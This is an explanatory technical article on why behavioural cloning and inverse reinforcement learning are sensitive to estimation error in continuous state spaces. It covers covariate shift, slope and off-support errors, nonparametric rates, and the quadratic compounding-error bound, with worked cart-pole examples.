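# Why behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning are sensitive to estimation error in continuous state spaces

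## What do behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning estimate?

Imitation learning trains a controller from recordings of an expert, human or machine, performing a task. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving. A driver must trade off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and choice of lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down the right weighting of these factors.

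The two classical methods are behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal that would explain those actions and then computes how best to pursue it. Both learn from a finite set of demonstrations, so their estimates are at least slightly wrong. Once the controller runs by itself, a slight error may stay slight or grow until the task fails.

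### States, policies and rewards

A common test problem for controllers is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The controller pushes the cart back and forth to keep the pole upright. The *state* at any instant consists of four real numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each number can take any value within a range, so the state space is continuous, unlike that of a board game, where one could in principle list every position. The *action* is the push, which can be continuous (a force of any size) or discrete (left or right at a fixed strength).

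The *transition dynamics*, here the laws of mechanics, determine the next state from the current state and action. If the outcome is random, they give a probability distribution over next states, $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A *policy* maps a state to an action or a probability distribution over actions, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, which is a sequence of states and actions. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of time steps in the task.

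A *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores a single step, for instance 1 while the pole stands and 0 once it has fallen. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole run. Later rewards often count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The discount factor also sets how far ahead rewards effectively count. At ten steps a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to about two seconds. With a fixed horizon, discounting is unnecessary and $\gamma$ can equal 1.

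The *value* of a state is the discounted reward that a policy can expect from there onwards, and the *Q-function* is the same quantity when the first action is free to differ from the policy's choice:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

For the cart, $Q^\pi(s,\text{left})$ is the expected total reward from pushing left once in state $s$ and then following the policy. Control engineers call the environment the "plant" and the policy the "controller", and they minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward.

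### Behavioural cloning

Cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The recipe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) is short: collect demonstrations, choose a family of policies $\pi_\theta$ (for instance neural networks with parameters $\theta$), choose a loss function, and adjust $\theta$ until the loss is as small as possible. For the cart, the input is the four state numbers and the output is the push. With $N$ recorded pairs of state and action, the squared-error loss is

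$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\pi_\theta(s_i)-a_i\big\|^2 .$$

The usual loss for a policy that outputs probabilities is the negative log-likelihood, $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$, which is small when the policy gives high probability to the expert's actions. If the policy adds Gaussian noise of fixed size to a predicted action, this loss equals the squared error up to a scale factor and a constant. Murphy writes the objective as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's action distribution is from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The expert's own randomness adds only a constant to that divergence, so minimising it amounts to maximising the likelihood.

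*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists simplicity and computational efficiency as the advantages of behavioural cloning. The method needs no reward, no model of the dynamics and no practice runs. It can also learn skills that are hard to describe, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026).

### Inverse reinforcement learning

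Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour makes sense, then gives that reward to a planner or a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which computes a policy. Abbeel and Ng justified inferring the reward first with an assumption that underlies all of reinforcement learning, that the reward is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. For example, a reward for keeping a pole balanced on a cart still applies if the pole is longer, whereas a list of the expert's pushes suits only the cart and conditions in which they were recorded.

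The early methods, since superseded, differ mainly in how they pick the reward, and later methods borrow from all of them. Among the many rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, looked for one under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. Abbeel and Ng matched features instead. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether a car is in the middle lane, so a policy's value depends only on its expected discounted feature totals. If a policy's totals are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its return is also within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for any true weights of bounded size, so the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

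In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) gave each path a probability that rises exponentially with its total reward, and chose the reward weights that made the recorded paths most likely. They fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The state space was large, with more than 300,000 road segments, but it was discrete, and its dynamics were known from the road network.

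In a current formulation, that of Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states may be continuous, actions are finite in number, and the data are a fixed log of states, actions and next states with no rewards in it. Kang assumes a *soft-optimal* expert, one that picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature. With the temperature at 1,

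$$\pi_E(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

The function $V$ is a softened version of the value defined earlier, in which the logarithm of a sum of exponentials stands in for a maximum. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and substituting the second leaves the reward on its own:

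$$r(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big].$$

The first term requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner has to estimate from the logged data. The last term is an average over next states, so it requires the dynamics, which the learner usually has to estimate too. The data do not include $V$, so the learner needs a further assumption to determine it.

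| Method | Estimated from the demonstrations | Also required |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | A map from states to actions | Nothing further |
| Feature matching | The expert's average feature totals, then reward weights | A list of features; dynamics or practice runs, to get the same totals for other policies |
| Soft-optimal model | The expert's action probabilities, often the dynamics, then the reward | An assumption that fixes $V$; dynamics or practice runs for the planning stage |

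Estimation error can enter a cloned policy in one place, but it can enter an inverse method in several. An error in the action probabilities or the dynamics passes into the reward, and an error in the reward passes into the policy that the planner computes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* notes that inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes the learner, once it has a reward, can try out actions in the environment and see what follows. Cloning does not need this interaction.

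### On-expert error and execution error

A learned policy can be wrong in two senses, and Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give each a formula. *On-expert error* is how far the learned policy's actions differ from the expert's on states the expert visits. In their main version it is a root-mean-square difference at each time step, added up over the horizon:

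$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\text{expert}}\,\big\|\hat a_t-\pi_E(s_t)\big\|^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \hat a_t\sim\hat\pi(s_t).$$

*Execution error* is the expected cost of running the learned policy $\hat\pi$ by itself minus the expected cost of running the expert policy $\pi_E$, or $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\text{cost}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\text{cost}]$. The first expectation is over the states the learner visits, whereas on-expert error is an expectation over the states the expert visits. Compounding error is the growth of execution error beyond on-expert error as the horizon lengthens.

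The standard check in supervised learning is to train a model on part of the data and score it on the rest. For a cloned policy, the held-out data are more demonstrations, so the test inputs are again states that the expert reached. A good score is therefore evidence of low on-expert error, and a larger test set only strengthens that evidence. This is enough for an image classifier, because the label it gives one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, but a policy's output does affect its next input.

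In a simplified model of the pole, the tilt $x$, in radians, grows by a tenth at each step unless a push $u$ corrects it, so $x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t+u_t$. The expert uses $u=-0.6x$, which halves any tilt at each step. Every demonstration starts with the pole exactly upright and therefore stays at $x=0$. Suppose one clone learns $u=-0.6x+0.001$ and another learns $u=0.001$ regardless of tilt. Both are off by exactly 0.001 on every state in the data, so testing on held-out demonstrations cannot distinguish them. When they run, the first settles at a tilt of 0.002 radians, about a tenth of a degree. The second reaches 1.16 radians, about 67 degrees, after 50 steps, by which time a real pole would be falling.

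The second clone fails because it soon meets tilted poles, which the demonstrations don't contain. This is *covariate shift*, the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learned policy reaches ("covariates" are the inputs of a regression). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists it among the primary obstacles to trustworthy deployment of cloned policies. *Physical AI* gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads a robot to observations it has never seen, and describes success as dependent on *coverage*, the extent to which the demonstrations include the states that matter at execution. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) also classes as covariate shift the case of a learner that faithfully copies an expert's mistakes. This case is better treated separately, because the fault is in the demonstrations and a clone with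 no estimation error would still reproduce it.

As Murphy warns, any policy trained by behavioural cloning can have low error on the states the expert tends to visit but large error on the states the policy itself tends to visit. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because a planner has to evaluate the inferred reward on states the expert never visited.

### The claim about sensitivity

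The abstract of *Conditional Kernel Imitation Learning for Continuous State Environments* (Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) describes both behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as "highly sensitive to estimation errors", and calls the problem "particularly acute" when the state space is continuous.

Their introduction gives the grounds briefly. They argue that cloning ignores the sequential nature of the task and generalises poorly to parts of the state space that the demonstrations seldom visit, so errors propagate, and they cite a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell for this. They also write that the policy from the second stage of the inverse method can be very sensitive to errors in the estimated reward, but they cite nothing for it. They add that the expert may not be optimising any reward at all, which is a reasonable but separate worry, because no amount of data would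 resolve it. They observe that recorded states in a continuous space never repeat and that most states never appear. They raise this as a difficulty for estimating transition probabilities and for methods that match whole distributions of states and actions, but they do not work out how it affects a cloned policy or an inferred reward.

Agrawal and colleagues use the claim to motivate a new algorithm, but do not prove it. The only theorem in their 2023 paper shows that their algorithm's density estimates converge to the truth as the data grow without limit. Their experiments compare the rewards that various methods earn from a few demonstrations, but do not measure estimation error. In *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning*, Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues (2024) left the claim out of the abstract. In the introduction, they describe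 reward estimation as ill-posed and cloning as vulnerable to error propagation and covariate shift, which is close to the earlier position but says less about continuous states. Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues (2025) kept the claim when they published the 2023 work under the same title at a conference on learning and control, and added an analysis of how much data their estimators need.

None of these versions of the claim quantifies "highly sensitive". A test would fix the size of an estimation error, measure the resulting execution error and how it changes with the horizon, and then compare discrete tasks with continuous ones. For behavioural cloning, the relevant estimation error is the on-expert error. For inverse reinforcement learning, it may be in the action probabilities, the feature averages, the dynamics or the reward, and a result for one of these may not hold for the others.

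## Why is estimation harder when states are continuous?

In a finite task, a learner can estimate by counting. Write $x$ for a state, $x'$ for the state that follows, $\eta(x,a)$ for the number of times that state $x$ and action $a$ occur together in the demonstrations, and $\eta(x,a,x')$ for the number of times that $x'$ comes next. For discrete tasks, Agrawal and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities as

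$$\hat P(x'\mid x,a)=\frac{\eta(x,a,x')}{\eta(x,a)},$$

and treat all next states as equally likely if the pair never occurs. Counting gives a policy in the same way, as the share of visits to $x$ on which the expert chose $a$. Each entry in such a table depends only on its own visits. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, one visit is enough to get that entry exactly right.

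Counting fails for the cart and pole, because continuous states practically never recur: each recorded state has a count of one, and every other state has a count of zero. To estimate anything about a new state, the learner has to assume *smoothness*: the expert acts similarly in similar states, and similar states lead to similar next states. For continuous states, Agrawal and colleagues replace the counts with a kernel estimate, which in simplified notation is

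$$\hat P(x'\mid x,a)=\frac{\sum_i w_i(x,a)\,K(x'-x'_i)}{\sum_i w_i(x,a)}.$$

The weight $w_i(x,a)$ falls as the $i$-th recorded pair gets further from $(x,a)$, and the kernel $K$ spreads each recorded next state into a hump of probability. Both have a width, called the *bandwidth*. If the bandwidth is narrow, the estimate depends on very few samples, and if it is wide, the estimate averages over states in which the expert behaves differently. A neural network relies on the same kind of assumption less explicitly. Its architecture and training procedure determine how it generalises between recorded states, and no single setting controls how far.

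Large discrete tasks also require generalisation, since a chess program has to choose moves in positions that nobody has recorded. But there are finitely many chess positions, so enough data would eventually cover them all, whereas no finite dataset can cover every state in a continuous space.

### The effect of dimension

One crude remedy is to cut each coordinate into bins and count visits to the resulting cells. Ten bins per coordinate give 100 cells in two dimensions, 10,000 for the four coordinates of the cart and pole, and a million in six dimensions. If 10,000 recorded states fall evenly at random, each cell in two dimensions gets about 100 visits. In four dimensions about 37% of the cells stay empty, and in six dimensions 99% do. With finer bins, the states grouped in a cell are more alike, but each cell gets fewer visits on average. Halving the bin width in six dimensions multiplies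 the number of cells by 64.

Smoothness allows a learner to do better than this, and statisticians have worked out how much better. Suppose that a function of $k$ variables is *$s$-times smooth*, meaning that its derivatives up to order $s$ exist and stay below a fixed bound. If $n$ points cover a $k$-dimensional cube evenly, the gaps between them are about $h=n^{-1/k}$ wide. A polynomial fitted to nearby points misses the function by at most a constant times $h^s$, so with noiseless samples the error shrinks in proportion to

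$$n^{-s/k}.$$

No algorithm can improve on this exponent for the whole class of such functions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove the lower bound by dividing the space into many small regions and tossing a coin to decide whether the function has a bump in each one. A bump of width $h$ can be about $h^s$ high without breaking the smoothness limit. When there are more regions than samples, many regions contain no sample, so the data are the same whether or not the function has bumps there.

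Noise slows learning further. The learner averages it out by pooling neighbouring samples, but a larger neighbourhood causes more blurring. A neighbourhood of width $h$ contains about $nh^k$ samples, so noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ contributes an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{nh^k}$, while blurring contributes about $h^s$. Setting the two equal gives an error of $(\sigma^2/n)^{s/(2s+k)}$, or $n^{-s/(2s+k)}$ for a fixed amount of noise. *Kriging prediction with isotropic Matérn correlations* (2019) traces this rate to Stone's 1982 work. For $s=2$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, the error scales are as follows, ignoring constants.

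| Variables $k$ | Cells at ten bins each | Without noise, $n^{-2/k}$ | With noise, $n^{-2/(4+k)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

Getting from 0.1 to 0.0001 with eight variables and no noise would take about $10^{16}$ samples.

DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, joined the two rates in one formula. In the simplest case the best achievable error is proportional to

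$$n^{-s/k}+\min\Big\{1,\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big)^{s/(2s+k)}\Big\}.$$

The noise term dominates once $\sigma$ exceeds the noiseless error. With two state variables, noise of $\sigma = 0.01$ in the recorded actions raises the error scale from 0.0001 to about 0.002. With eight variables, the same noise has little effect because the gaps between samples already cause an error of about 0.1.

The noiseless rate applies to a deterministic expert whose exact actions are recorded, such as another controller. The noisy rate applies to most human demonstrators. It also applies to the action probabilities that inverse reinforcement learning needs, because each recorded action is one random draw from the distribution the learner must estimate. Random dynamics are even harder to estimate, because the density of the next state given the current one depends on both states. For the cart and pole, this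 density is a function of eight continuous variables, four for each state, plus the action.

These rates assume well-placed samples. Krieg, Novak and Sonnleitner (2021), in *Recovery of Sobolev functions restricted to iid sampling*, showed that independent random points do as well as the best-chosen ones, apart from a logarithmic factor when error is measured as the worst case over the whole domain. Their result covers any distribution that gives every small ball at least a fixed fraction of its probability under a uniform distribution. Demonstrations don't meet this condition over the whole state space, because a competent expert keeps the pole close to upright. Successive states in one run are also not independent. The rates are therefore a guide, probably an optimistic one, to accuracy in the region where the expert spends its time.

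Concentrated data also have an advantage. If the expert's states vary in only two of eight directions, a learner that exploits this faces a two-variable problem on those states, and its error there can be small. But the data contain no information about the other six directions.

The rates also describe the worst case over all policies that satisfy the smoothness assumption, and many experts follow simpler policies. If the learner knows that the expert's push is a fixed linear function of $k$ coordinates, then $k$ noiseless samples at linearly independent values of those coordinates determine it exactly.

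### Exact matching fails when actions are continuous

Whether a policy counts as well estimated depends on how error is measured. The *zero-one loss* is the probability that the predicted action differs from the expert's. In a finite task with a deterministic expert, this loss falls towards zero as the demonstrations cover more of the states. Simchowitz and colleagues show that it need not fall at all when actions are continuous, even if the estimation problem is very easy.

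Their problem has one state variable $z$ between 0 and 1 and an expert $g(z)$ that is *1-Lipschitz*, meaning its output never changes by more than its input. The learner sees $g$ without noise at $n$ random points. Joining these points with straight lines gives an average error of about $1/n$, since the gaps are about $1/n$ wide and $g$ can change by at most a gap's width within it. Krieg and colleagues show that, if the two ends of the interval are joined, the average error for the worst such function approaches $1/(2n)$, or 0.0005 for 1,000 samples. Yet for any $n$ and any learning algorithm, there are functions in this class for which the zero-one loss is 1.

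The proof uses a random expert $g$, which is a sum of $D$ cosine waves, with $D$ larger than $n$. The weight of each wave is drawn from a continuous range, and the ranges shrink fast enough for the faster waves that $g$ is always 1-Lipschitz. Each sample $(z_i,g(z_i))$ gives one linear equation in the $D$ weights, so after $n$ samples at least $D-n$ combinations of weights remain undetermined and still have a continuous distribution. At almost every new point, the value of $g$ depends on those combinations, so it also has a continuous distribution given the data. Any prediction, even a randomized one, therefore misses the exact value with probability 1. The same argument works for $s$-times smooth functions, even though their average error falls as fast as $n^{-s}$.

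The result carries over to several standard distances between probability distributions. *Total-variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event. When the expert is deterministic, it puts all its probability on one action, and the total-variation distance between learner and expert equals the zero-one loss, so it stays at its maximum of 1. *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of the two densities, also stays at 1, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite in both directions. By all these measures, a clone that is always off by 0.001 is as bad as one that is always off by 1. The standard guarantees for cloning in discrete tasks apply only when one of these quantities is small.

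The impossibility comes from continuous actions, not continuous states. If the controller can push only left or right, a learner can match the expert exactly over most of the state space and err only near the boundary where the expert switches sides. Experts that act randomly are also easier to match. If the expert and clone both add Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to their pushes, and their average pushes differ by 0.001, the total-variation distance between their action distributions is only about 0.004.

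Engineers can also sort the actions into discrete bins, which is common in robot models built on language-model architectures. Cao and Xie (2026) analyse this approach in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*. The learner can then predict the right bin, but the robot executes a representative action from that bin instead of the expert's exact one. With 256 equal bins for pushes between −1 and 1, the difference can reach 0.004, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

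### Errors in value, in slope and off the data

Squared-error training minimises average distance, which is a less strict measure than exact matching. However, average distance measures only the first of three errors that affect a policy in execution. The *value error* is the difference between the learned and expert actions at a single state the expert visits. The *slope error* is the difference between the two policies' derivatives, which describe how their actions respond to a small change of state. The *off-support error* is the difference between their actions at states the demonstrations do not reach.

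Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, connect the three with a Taylor expansion. Let $e(x)=\hat\pi(x)-\pi_E(x)$ be the error at state $x$. If the expert would be at $x$ and the learner has drifted to $\hat x$, then

$$\|e(\hat x)\|\;\le\;\|e(x)\|+\|\nabla e(x)\|\,\|\hat x-x\|+O\big(\|\hat x-x\|^2\big).$$

The first term on the right is the value error, and the second is the slope error multiplied by the drift. The remainder depends on how sharply the two policies curve between the two states. Testing on held-out demonstrations measures only the first term, but the slope error influences whether a drift dies out or grows.

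A policy can have a tiny value error and a completely wrong slope. In the simplified model of the pole, the expert pushes with $u=-0.6x$ when the tilt is $x$ radians. Take a clone that uses

$$u=-0.6x+0.001\sin(600x).$$

The clone never differs from the expert by more than 0.001, at any tilt. But the derivative of the added ripple is $0.6\cos(600x)$, which is 0.6 when the pole is upright. There the clone's slope is $-0.6+0.6=0$, so it doesn't respond to a very small tilt. At other tilts its slope is as steep as −1.2. If the recorded tilts were all multiples of $\pi/600$ (about 0.0052) radians, the ripple would be zero at all of them, and the clone would fit the data perfectly.

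This ripple needs a very sharp curvature, with a second derivative of up to 360, so an assumption of smoothness would rule it out. An inequality that Corrigan, Wallin and Wanner (2008) quote in *A sampling inequality for fractional order Sobolev semi-norms using arbitrary order data* gives the general relationship. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest sample, $\varepsilon$ the largest value error at the samples, and $M$ a bound on the derivatives of order $s$ of the error. Then the slope error is at most a constant times

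$$\delta^{\,s-1}M+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

Denser sampling reduces the first term but increases the second. Value errors of 0.001 at points 0.001 apart can leave a slope error of about 1, because calculating the slope divides the difference in values by the small distance between the points.

Estimates of slopes therefore improve more slowly with more data than estimates of values. In *Minimax optimality for sequential gradient-free minimization of smooth functions and their derivatives*, Paquier, Tsybakov and colleagues (2026) show that a standard estimator learns first derivatives from noisy samples with an error of about $n^{-(s-1)/(2s+k)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. For $s=2$ and 10,000 samples, that is about 0.22 with two variables and 0.46 with eight, compared with 0.05 and 0.22 for values. They also prove that, if the learner can assume only smoothness, choosing each sample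 point based on earlier results gives no better rate for finding the minimum of such a derivative than sampling uniformly at random.

For demonstrations, the spread of the expert's states matters as much as their number. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if a smooth error function has bounded second derivatives and average size $\varepsilon$ over a ball of radius $\Delta$, its slope at the centre is at most a constant times $\sqrt{k}\,(\varepsilon/\Delta+\Delta)$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bracketed term is about 0.06 if the states fill a ball of radius 0.03. If they fill only a ball of radius 0.001, it is about 1, which is larger than the expert's slope of 0.6 in the pole example. A skilled expert who barely deviates from the ideal path therefore provides accurate values but almost no information about slopes. If the pole is exactly upright in every demonstration, the radius is zero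 and the data do not limit the slope error at all.

Even within the data, a small average error allows large errors at some states, since an average of 0.001 is compatible with an error of 1 on one state in a thousand. The error outside the data is even less constrained, because only the smoothness assumption limits it. If neither policy's action changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, their disagreement at distance $r$ from the nearest recorded state can be as large as the error at that state plus $2Lr$. More demonstrations from the same expert mostly land in the same region, so they hardly reduce $r$ elsewhere. Far from the data, a kernel estimate with Gaussian weights essentially repeats the action from the nearest recorded state, even if that action is no longer suitable, and a neural network's output depends on incidental details of its training.

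Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a clone stays close to a stable expert's path if its actions are accurate throughout a tube around that path. They add that there is no obvious way to guarantee this accuracy from expert trajectories alone, because the expert may never visit most of the tube.

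## How fast do cloning errors grow when states and actions are discrete?

Demonstrations cannot guarantee that a clone will act well once it leaves the expert's path. In a discrete task, however, the clone's extra loss grows at most with the square of the horizon, even if it takes the worst possible action at every step after its first mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Agrawal and colleagues cite that paper when they write that cloning errors propagate.

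### The quadratic bound

The result applies to a deterministic expert and to any task in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $e$ be the zero-one loss on the expert's states, which is the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps of the expert's runs. Writing $C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

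$$C(\hat\pi)\;\le\;C(\pi_E)+eH^2 .$$

To see why, imagine that the clone and the expert start in the same state and meet the same chance events. As long as the clone chooses the expert's actions, both pass through the same states. The clone therefore makes its first mistake on a state that the expert also visits, where the probability of a mistake is known to be $e$. (Assume for now that it is the same at every step.) The chance of at least one mistake in the first $t$ steps is at most $te$. Without a mistake, step $t$ costs the clone exactly what it costs the expert, and after a mistake it costs at most 1 more. The expected extra cost of step $t$ is thus at most $te$, and the total is at most

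$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}te=\frac{eH(H+1)}{2}\le eH^2 .$$

Even if mistakes are more likely at some steps than at others, the chance of having made one by any given step is at most $eH$. There are $H$ steps, so the bound $eH^2$ still holds.

With $e=0.001$ and $H=100$, the clone agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time and has about a 10% chance of erring at least once in a run. The bound on the extra cost is $0.001\times 100^2=10$, out of a maximum of 100. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains the quadratic growth by considering when the first mistake happens. It comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$, and a clone that never recovers incurs a cost of 1 on each of the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. Summing over $t$ gives an expected extra cost of 4.9. If each mistake added a cost of 1 only on the step where it happened, the total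 would be 0.1.

| Horizon $H$ | Each mistake costs one step | The first mistake ruins the rest of the run | Bound $eH^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

*Extra cost for $e=0.001$.*

At 1,000 steps the bound equals the highest possible cost and is no longer informative.

Quadratic growth does occur. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it sees the correct previous item and errs with probability $e$. At test time it sees its own previous prediction, and the expected number of errors is

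$$\frac{H}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2e)^{H+1}}{4e}+\frac12 .$$

For $e=0.001$ and $H=100$ this is 4.7, compared with 0.1 when the model is given the correct items. The formula applies to a sequence made up of two symbols, in which one wrong prediction makes all later ones wrong until a second error reverses the first.

### The performance difference lemma

The derivation above assumes that every mistake is as harmful as possible. A more exact analysis uses the *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The lemma gives the difference in total reward between policies A and B as a sum over the steps of a run of A. Each term is how much more or less reward would follow from A's action than from B's, if B chose every later action.

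Kakade and Langford stated the lemma for discounted rewards, and Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a short proof of that version. With a fixed horizon, the proof only requires a series of mixed runs. Let the clone act for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. With $t=0$ this is the expert's run, and with $t=H$ it is the clone's. Raising $t$ by one changes a single action, in a state that the clone has reached, and the expert acts afterwards. Writing $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and adding up the $H$ changes gives

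$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\hat\pi}\Big[V_t^{\pi_E}(s_t)-Q_t^{\pi_E}(s_t,\hat a_t)\Big].$$

The same argument with the roles exchanged, so that the expert acts first and the clone takes over, gives

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi_E}\Big[Q_t^{\hat\pi}\big(s_t,\pi_E(s_t)\big)-V_t^{\hat\pi}(s_t)\Big].$$

Both equations are exact. The second averages over the expert's states, which are the ones in the demonstrations. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, then $Q^{\hat\pi}$ is between 0 and $H$, so a disagreement at one step can reduce the total reward by at most $H$. The probability of disagreement averages $e$ over the $H$ steps, so the expected loss of reward is again at most $eH^2$. Simchowitz and colleagues state more generally that if the clone's $Q$-values always lie between 0 and $B$, its execution error is at most $B$ times its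 zero-one loss summed over the horizon.

The first equation can give a much better bound when the expert can recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues suppose that one wrong action, followed by expert behaviour, adds at most $u$ to the total cost. The clone's extra cost is then at most $u$ times $H$ times its mistake rate. For example, a wrong turn might add five steps to a delivery robot's route. With a mistake rate of 0.001 and $H=100$, the bound is 0.5 instead of 10.

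However, this bound uses the clone's mistake rate on the states it reaches itself, which the demonstrations don't measure. A robot trained without recordings of the wrong corridor may be unable to leave it, even though the expert could. A bound can therefore count mistakes on the expert's states and depend on how the clone acts afterwards, or count them on the clone's less familiar states and depend on how the expert would act afterwards. Ross and colleagues used the second kind to justify DAgger, in which the expert labels states that the clone has reached.

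### Can a better algorithm avoid quadratic growth?

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the mistake rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues instead asked how well any algorithm can do with $N$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, in a task with a finite state set $\mathcal{S}$. The expert may use a different policy at each time step, so the learner has one table entry for each combination of state and time step.

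They first analysed a clone that copies the expert wherever the table has an entry and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. A state that the expert visits with probability $p$ at a given time is missing from all $N$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^N$. Its expected contribution to the mistake rate is at most $p(1-p)^N$, which is small both for common states, because they are rarely missing, and for very rare ones, because they seldom matter. Summed over all states, the expected mistake rate is at most $\tfrac49|\mathcal{S}|/N$. The quadratic bound then gives an expected loss of reward of order

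$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H^2}{N}.$$

No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The proof uses a task with one common state and many rare ones, each drawn with probability $1/(N+1)$. The expert's action earns a reward and leads to a new random state. Any other action leads to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the run. With 999 demonstrations and 100 rare states, the learner meets a rare state missing from its table on about 3.7% of steps and has to guess.

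This proof was needed because Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth is about a clone that errs at a given rate, whatever the cause. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a single demonstration is enough for cloning to reproduce the expert perfectly in that example.

The lower bound also holds if the learner can query the expert during $N$ practice runs of its own. In the dead-end task, a learner that departs from the expert's advice reaches the dead end at once and learns nothing more, so the most informative practice run follows the expert throughout and yields the same data as a demonstration. Queries can help a great deal when the expert knows how to recover, as the bound with $u$ shows, but they can't help when mistakes are irreversible.

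Knowing the dynamics does help in the worst case. For a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues propose an algorithm that copies the expert on the states in one half of the demonstrations. On the remaining states, it uses the known transition probabilities to choose actions whose consequences match what happened in the other half. Its expected loss is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}}{N},\;H\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{N}}\right\}.$$

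For $H=100$, replacing $H^2$ with $H^{3/2}$ reduces the bound by a factor of ten, ignoring constants. The paper's best lower bound for known dynamics is $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$, which leaves open whether the remaining factor of $\sqrt H$ is avoidable. The algorithm is also hard to run exactly because it must optimise a polynomial of degree $H$, but an approximate solution is enough for a similar guarantee.

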